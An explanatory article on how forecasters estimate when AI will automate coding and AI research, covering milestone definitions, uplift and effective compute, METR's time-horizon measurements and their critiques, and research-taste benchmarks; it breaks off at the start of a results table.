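# How forecasters estimate when AI will automate coding and AI research

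## The milestones and the measures

AI timelines forecasting means estimating when advances in artificial intelligence will happen. Some forecasters estimate when AI systems will write all the code at a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and when they will also do the research that produces better AI systems. Forecasters single out this work because AI that improves AI could make every later advance come sooner.

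Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding in March 2027 and AI research that August. The group then moved its dates later, and has since moved them earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it likely that AI will take over AI research in 2027. Many of the measurements behind such dates come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

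### Four milestones

An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter version for its calculations. If a present-day company replaced all its human coders with the AI and gave it 5% of the company's computing power, or compute, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This compares whole workforces, so an AC may be worse than a good engineer at some tasks if it makes up the difference on others. No company is likely to run the test, because it would have to give up AI for a year to measure how its engineers work without it, so whether AC has arrived will have to be estimated even after the fact.

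Forecasts from 2025 mostly concern a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined it as an AI that a company could run, again on 5% of its compute, as 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with every agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. For a company with 100 engineers, that means 3,000 agents doing the work of 90,000 of its best people, whereas an AC need only match the 100. In one of their models, Lifland and Jurkovic allowed about four months to reach the extra speed and lower running cost, with an 80% interval from two weeks to 30 months. Part of any difference between a superhuman-coder date from 2025 and an AC date from 2026 therefore comes from the definitions.

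A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition has also become less demanding. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required the skill of the best researcher at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the number. Under the current definition, a SAR must match a staff whose researchers are all as good as the best one, using 1% of the company's compute, and must also qualify as an AC.

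An AI that can do all the coding may still be unable to do all the research, which also takes skill at choosing which experiments to run and reading their results. Forecasters call this skill research taste. Suppose a team wonders whether a new way of ordering the training data would make a model learn faster. An AC can write and debug the code for the test in minutes, but somebody still has to judge whether this idea deserves computing time more than twenty others do, wait while the test model trains, and decide whether a small improvement is real. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to acquire research taste later than coding ability. AI has a great deal of code to learn from, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, but it is much harder to check whether an experiment was worth running.

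Compute also limits how much automated coding speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that making coding about 100 times as fast would make AI software improve only about five times as fast, because experiments would take as long as before. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, a 55% chance that the missing skills would need new training environments, and a 30% chance that there would be a real scientific obstacle. If there is a gap, they thought humans working without AI would need about four years to cross it (80% interval 1.5 to 10 years). When they included the speedup from the new coders, their median for the gap fell to 0.3 years. All of these numbers are judgements, and the 0.3-year median depends heavily on the fivefold guess. If automated coding speeds up research less than that, the gap could again be closer to years.

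Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project uses this milestone to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI) when it charts its forecasts. The working definition is an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it existed today and had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI compute. An AI might run a laboratory's whole research programme through text and code but still be unable to do some of those jobs because it misreads engineering drawings. How long such gaps would last is poorly understood, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

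### Uplift, acceleration and effective compute

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output or speed of the people using it. An uplift of 1x means AI has no effect, and 2x means an engineer does in one week what would otherwise have taken two. At 10x, it is as if a researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* against picturing 10x as turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people never get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person.

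In the AI Futures Project's model, the gain in coding speed is roughly the square root of the gain in headcount, so making every coder ten times as fast has about the same effect as having a hundred times as many coders. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether an uplift figure refers to speed or headcount, and whether it covers coding alone or everything a researcher does. If a survey leaves this open, respondents will be answering different questions.

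Acceleration of AI progress is how many times faster AI models are improving than they did in an earlier period. Staff could double their coding speed and barely change it, because their labour is only one input to a better model. Cotra roughly estimates that AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to keep progress there at twice its old pace. The twofold figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Extra chips or staff can also accelerate progress, so forecasters must subtract their effects to isolate AI's contribution. After allowing for other causes, Lifland and colleagues credit AI with an acceleration of 1.7x, and they stress that this is a much larger effect than making the workforce 1.7 times as productive.

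To measure the pace of progress, forecasters need a scale for comparing successive models. Many use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company trains its next model with three times the compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much compute to get the same result, effective compute has risen ninefold. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year.

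Software efficiency here means how much less training compute a company needs to reach the same capability, so any estimate of it depends on the test used to measure capability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and add that the idea of a single quantity of training compute that determines a model's ability has become doubtful. Their website now shows by default the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

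### From a measurement to a date

Every forecast of this kind has four parts, whether or not its author states them. The indicator is something people can measure now, and the trend is how it changes over time. The threshold is the value of the indicator at which the milestone counts as reached. The link is a reason to believe that the milestone really has arrived when the indicator reaches that value.

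The simplest forecast in the *Q2.5* update makes a good specimen. The indicator is coding uplift, which Kokotajlo put at 2x in August 2026. For the trend, Kokotajlo assumed that the part of the uplift above 1x doubles every five months. (One subtracts the 1 because an uplift of 1x is no effect at all.) The threshold is 20x. If $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ the threshold and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

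$$t = D \log_2 \frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and AC arrives in May 2028.

Raising the threshold to 32x, the median value in the group's full model, while keeping the other inputs fixed moves the date only to September 2028. Changing only the doubling time, to the 3.5 months that Lifland and colleagues derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings the date forward to November 2027. Changing only today's uplift, to 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, delays AC to the spring of 2030. An error in estimating how much AI helps engineers today can therefore shift the date by two years, compared with months for an error in the threshold.

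The link between how much AI speeds up engineers and whether it can replace them is harder to quantify. An engineer who hands 95% of the work to an AI that finishes it instantly, and does the other 5% by hand, works 20 times as fast as before. Whether the company could manage without that engineer depends on what is in the 5%.

Another common indicator is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Thresholds are often little more than educated guesses, and forecasters revise them. Kokotajlo at one point thought an AC would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success. He lowered this to one year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the time horizon doubled steadily every four months, the doubling time Kokotajlo then assumed,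 AI would reach the lower threshold about six months sooner.

Most forecasters start by assuming that the time horizon grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled this by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, their median, ten doublings take 29 months, compared with 45 months under exponential growth. The shrinking intervals add up to 45 months even over infinitely many doublings, so the superexponential curve reaches infinity at that point. This represents the idea that an AI might at some point match people on tasks of any length, not that it will have worked on an infinitely long task. An exponential curve has no such point because it always stays finite.

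This choice can outweigh everything else in a forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the setting for superexponential growth could by itself move the AC date in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2049. The note also expresses doubt that anyone can determine this setting, because long time horizons are too poorly defined.

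### Reading the dates

A careful forecast is a spread of probability over many years, and a single date is only a summary of it. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave these distributions for the arrival of AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (the median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
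| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon AC might arrive, but differ by 40 years on how late it might be. Lifland's median is January 2030, with a 10% chance that AC arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived by late 2070. With a range this wide, the median isn't a prediction that AC will arrive around 2030, and its arrival in 2028 or its absence in 2035 would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

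All three distributions have a short stretch before the median and a long tail after it, because AC cannot arrive in the past but could be late by any amount. In a distribution of this shape, the single most likely year, called the mode, tends to come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

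Several newspapers misreported how the forecasts behind *AI 2027* had changed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The median had slipped by publication, though the whole team still saw 2027 as at or near the most likely year. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. Newspapers including the Guardian, the Independent and the Washington Post then correctly reported that the dates had slipped by years, but they compared the output of a new model with the old most likely year instead of the old median. They also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the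 AI Futures Project corrects these errors and admits that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

The date a model produces can also differ from the forecaster's considered view. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC with Lifland's settings, while Lifland's own median was mid-2032. Lifland added most of the difference to allow for undiscovered limitations and mistakes in the model, and for a possible shortage of training data.

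Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the group was unclear on this point. Its supporting documents implied an allowance for political and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. If governments or companies now hold AI development back and 2027 ends without a SAR, that will not show the November forecast was wrong, because its condition was not met. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause. The condition also makes the group's dates hard to compare with surveys or prediction markets, where people may already have allowed for a slowdown.

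## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Time horizons come from a test that other people can rerun, whereas Kokotajlo's uplift figure of 2x is one person's judgement of how much AI helps. Forecasters have relied heavily on time horizons. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the trend in METR's time horizons, despite its flaws, was still the best single piece of evidence about when AI will take over coding.

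METR measures task length because AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing steps together than with any single step, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour machine-learning problems. A program scores every task.

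METR then timed people on the same tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

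Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeds if it scores at least as well as humans did. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score that people reached in about eight hours.

METR next fits a curve for each agent that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

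Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Setting $p$ to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which is a shallow curve. Doubling the task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the model's chance of success only from 50% to 40%, and raising it to 80% requires a task about ten times shorter than 12 hours. If $\beta$ were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

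Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope gives the doubling time. To get error bars, METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times on random selections of its tasks and attempts.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so the AI's chance of success can be much higher or lower on any particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when OpenAI released it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times,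 not as a 1,000-hour task.

### The trend since 2019

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend in which the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. METR announced this seven-month doubling time in March 2025, and much of that year's forecasting assumed it. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was above the trend and that growth might have sped up in 2024, but only seven frontier models were recent enough to test this.

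METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measurements in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old results for the three oldest models. The new version shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The trend became steeper because older models did worse on the new suite (the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and some recent ones did better (GPT-5's rose by 55%). METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two suites share 155 tasks, but the change still shortened the recent doubling time by about a fifth.

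Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives these values:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

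In those three months the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. Some commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay on the faster trend, took the mismatch as a sign that noise had inflated the 50% figures. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, even though it had already made Cotra's January forecast look too cautious.

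In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

In November, METR published a further update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that pace, 12 hours in February would have become 40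 hours by the end of August, so the new figure is roughly in line with the old trend.

### From a horizon to a date

Take Kokotajlo's threshold for an AC, an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes, the number of doublings is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{2000}{1.17} \approx 10.7$$

If every doubling takes $D$ months, the wait is $nD$. If the first takes $D$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, the wait is

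$$t = D\,\frac{1-r^{\,n}}{1-r}$$

With a first doubling of four months and $r = 0.9$, this comes to 27 months. The dates below all count from February 2026.

| Doubling time | 1 work-month (167 hours) | 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 3 work-years (6,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, constant | April 2030 | May 2032 | April 2033 |
| 4 months, constant | July 2028 | September 2029 | March 2030 |
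| 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | November 2027 | May 2028 | July 2028 |

The assumed growth rate affects the forecast far more than the threshold does. Raising the threshold from one work-year to three adds 11 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only two months if each doubling takes less time than the last. With these shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite by June 2029, before it would reach even one work-year at a constant doubling time of four months. With the 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026, the horizon would reach one work-year in May 2029.

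Errors in the starting horizon matter less, because a horizon that is off by a factor of two shifts the date by only one doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, 27 to 170 minutes, has the horizon reaching one year between April 2029 and early 2030. The choice of success rate matters more. Starting from the 50% horizon of 12 hours makes the date about 13 months earlier, in the summer of 2028.

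In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one work-month. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to start being useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extrapolating from the 2024–2025 trend instead gave 2027 or even late 2026. They warned that the interval covered only measurement error. Most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether real work differs from the test tasks, which the interval left out.

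### Whether each doubling will take less time

One argument for superexponential growth is that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how sharply the curve will bend.

*AIs with reliable 1-month time horizons will basically not be time-horizon-limited* argues that an AI that could reliably complete month-long tasks would be no more limited by task length than people are. If so, going from a month to a year should take much less progress than going from one hour to twelve, though each is a twelvefold increase. AI could also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected this effect, but they also thought companies might be unable to keep increasing compute as fast as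 they have, which would slow progress.

Growth has sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This could be the start of a superexponential curve or a one-time speedup.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth was temporary. AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. A company can expand this training quickly while it uses a small share of the company's compute, but once that share is large, the training can grow only as fast as total compute. The essay therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to a seven-month doubling. The 3.6-month figure from November is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but growth could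 still slow in 2027.

Comparing how well different curves fit the data has not settled which one to extrapolate. METR tested a linear trend and a hyperbolic trend (one that reaches infinity at a finite date) on models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than either. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which uses the version 1.1 data, found four reasonable curves that fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. Including older models would probably rule some of them out, since a curve that fits the models of 2023 to 2026 may fit GPT-2 badly. But there are only a few older models, and what they could do in 2019 is weak evidence about time horizons of a year.

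The recent figures don't show the doubling time shrinking so far. The time horizon doubled about nine times between the November 2023 GPT-4, at 3.6 minutes, and late 2026, when it reached a working week. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen by about 60%. METR's estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days in January 2026, and the November figure is closer to 110. The two estimates are based on different tasks, so they don't prove that growth slowed, but a 60% fall should have been visible.

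*AI 2027* plotted a superexponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader commenting on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would close the gap that year. No model did, and at the end of the year GPT-5.2 had an 80% horizon of 66 minutes, about a quarter of the four hours on the curve.

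Part of the speed-up may come from measuring task difficulty in human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder, so an AI's time horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. Models passed through this range between GPT-4 and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, and their horizons would have risen quickly in those years even if their skill had improved at a steady rate. Above 30 minutes, however, Fithian found that each tenfold increase added nearly the same difficulty, so this effect cannot explain the rise from one hour to about 12 over the following year.

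A single change in the growth rate around 2024 fits this record better than a growth rate that keeps rising. Forecasters who assume superexponential growth expect the pattern to change when AI can complete longer tasks, or when it does more of the research.

### What a year-long horizon would mean

Even a perfect extrapolation only predicts when AI will reach a given test score, and it is doubtful whether an AI with any finite score would be an AC. Every task in the original suite is self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or without any help. Kwa thinks the question has no right answer because METR had no tasks that involve going back and forth with a human.

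Reliability raises a similar problem. Some work is only worth handing over at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty without distorting the result. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI takes over, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

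Time horizons are also based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. METR gave contractors some unresolved problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. An AC has to replace engineers who know their code. Measured against those engineers, a 70-minute horizon becomes 4 to 14 minutes, which would delay AC by 9 to 17 months if horizons double every four months. This may overestimate the delay, since an AI able to work on one project for a month might learn the code as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues suggested this when they chose their one-month threshold.

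Some of these doubts could make the forecast dates earlier. If a reliable one-month horizon is enough, the constant four-month doubling gives July 2028, more than a year before the date for one work-year. A company might also reorganise its work into short, checkable pieces, so that an AC would need a shorter horizon than its engineers' current projects suggest.

### Objections to the measurements, and METR's replies

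*How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of the best models rose from about one hour to about four during 2025, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. METR responded partly by adding tasks. In version 1.1 of the suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR accepts that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It is more confident in the trend than in individual horizons, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together.

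In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry tests METR's own methods and shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could have trained a model on them. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the suite's five remaining RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how noisy estimates from a small suite are.

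The human times are another weak point. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the other 26. Barry found that an estimate is typically within a factor of four of the true length, and one person's timed attempt within a factor of three. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping every task at eight hours cut recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. A statistical correction, which adds more noise to the data, measures the effect, and extrapolates back to data without noise, lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. Barry warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers. Even the lowest is only a little more than one doubling below 12 hours, and the correction slightly raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on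 the full suite.

An error that grew with task length would do more harm, because it would change the slope of the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could also be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

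Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the people METR timed as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa concedes that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Replacing everyone METR timed with faster people would shorten every horizon by a similar factor and leave the doubling time unchanged, but it would delay the date at which AI reaches a given threshold, as with the maintainers.

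METR also tested the shape of the curve. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried also lowered recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised 80% horizons, by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR corrected a separate mistake in its fitting, and the correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. These changes are a reason to distrust small differences between models. They barely affect a forecast that starts from the 80% horizon, since doubling that horizon brings the date forward by one doubling time.

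The software around a model can also change its score, because it determines which tools the agent has and how the agent uses them. When METR moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, a difference well within the error bars. On the new, larger task suite, the two systems gave very similar results for the three models METR compared.

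Critics and METR agree most about the tasks being tidier than much real work, which often lacks their clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance on the messier half still improved at a similar rate and showed no sign of a plateau. But even the messier tasks had automatic scores. In March 2026 METR asked the maintainers of software projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

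Tidy tasks could exaggerate how fast time horizons are growing, as well as how long they are. Tasks that can be scored automatically are well suited to reinforcement learning, so companies can train models on problems much like METR's. The research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Growth was exponential in other domains too, but a gap that large makes the software trend a poor guide to TED-AI, which has to cover nearly all mental work.

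Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies already contradict the graph. Naam compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they came from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, not from METR's measurements. Critics have told Naam that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. If the growth rate is right and only the level is wrong, a 33-fold error means five more doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. Over several years, slower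 growth would delay AC by far more than 20 months, but four months of data from one company is limited evidence.

By 2026 the old suite was also nearly saturated. Its longest tasks took about 30 hours, so once a model passed most of them, few tasks were left to constrain the upper end of the curve. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends past 60 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make, and paying people to spend weeks on each one costs even more.

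METR's November update tried to test models on longer and less tidy tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. An automated coder (AC) might not need that sort of judgement, but a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need it to decide which experiments are worth running.

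## Benchmarks of research work and composite capability scores

METR's time-horizon tasks mostly don't require choosing which experiments to run, but several groups have built tests that more closely resemble research. The best known is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems of eight hours each, which METR later included in its time-horizon suite.

### Tests made from research tasks

METR published RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research problems, in November 2024. In one problem, the agent has to make a program for a graphics chip run faster. In another, it has to use small training runs to work out the best settings for a large one. In each problem, the agent starts from a poor solution and improves it as much as it can in the time allowed. METR scales the scores so that the starting solution gets 0 and the designers' own strong solution gets 1. For comparison, 61 human specialists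 made 71 eight-hour attempts at the problems.

Whether people or AI did better depended on the time limit. With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the specialists. With eight hours, the specialists were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the specialists scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained much less from extra time than the specialists did. Claude Opus 4.6's results on the same problems showed that those agents are now long out of date.

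OpenAI's PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Snorkel AI now offers a harder edition, according to its *PaperBench*, designed for current models instead of the 2024 models that OpenAI designed for. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a newer test, AIRS-Bench, to study an agent that could propose far more solutions than it could run. Adding a language model to predict the most promising proposal raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711. When the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, the score reached 0.729.

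Foster and colleagues got this gain by improving the choice of experiments. A better coding agent could also have raised the score, and a forecaster who saw only the total wouldn't know which had improved. The difference matters because an AC needs to code well, while a SAR also needs to choose experiments well.

### Measuring research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures taste separately by dividing the work between a "Researcher" and a coding agent. The Researcher, either a model or a human expert, describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes the code. The coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports the numbers without drawing conclusions.

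Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research wrote eight tasks and keep them secret so that nobody can train a model on them. They published one unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small language model learns to predict good text in all nine. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, but each language counts equally, so the Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the Mandarin and how often to repeat the Zulu. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

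Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field before they started. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert. An average of three experts tried each task, so the baseline is higher than a typical expert's result.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2x. Jaffe and Sherburn also compare final scores, regardless of how much compute was used.

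| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
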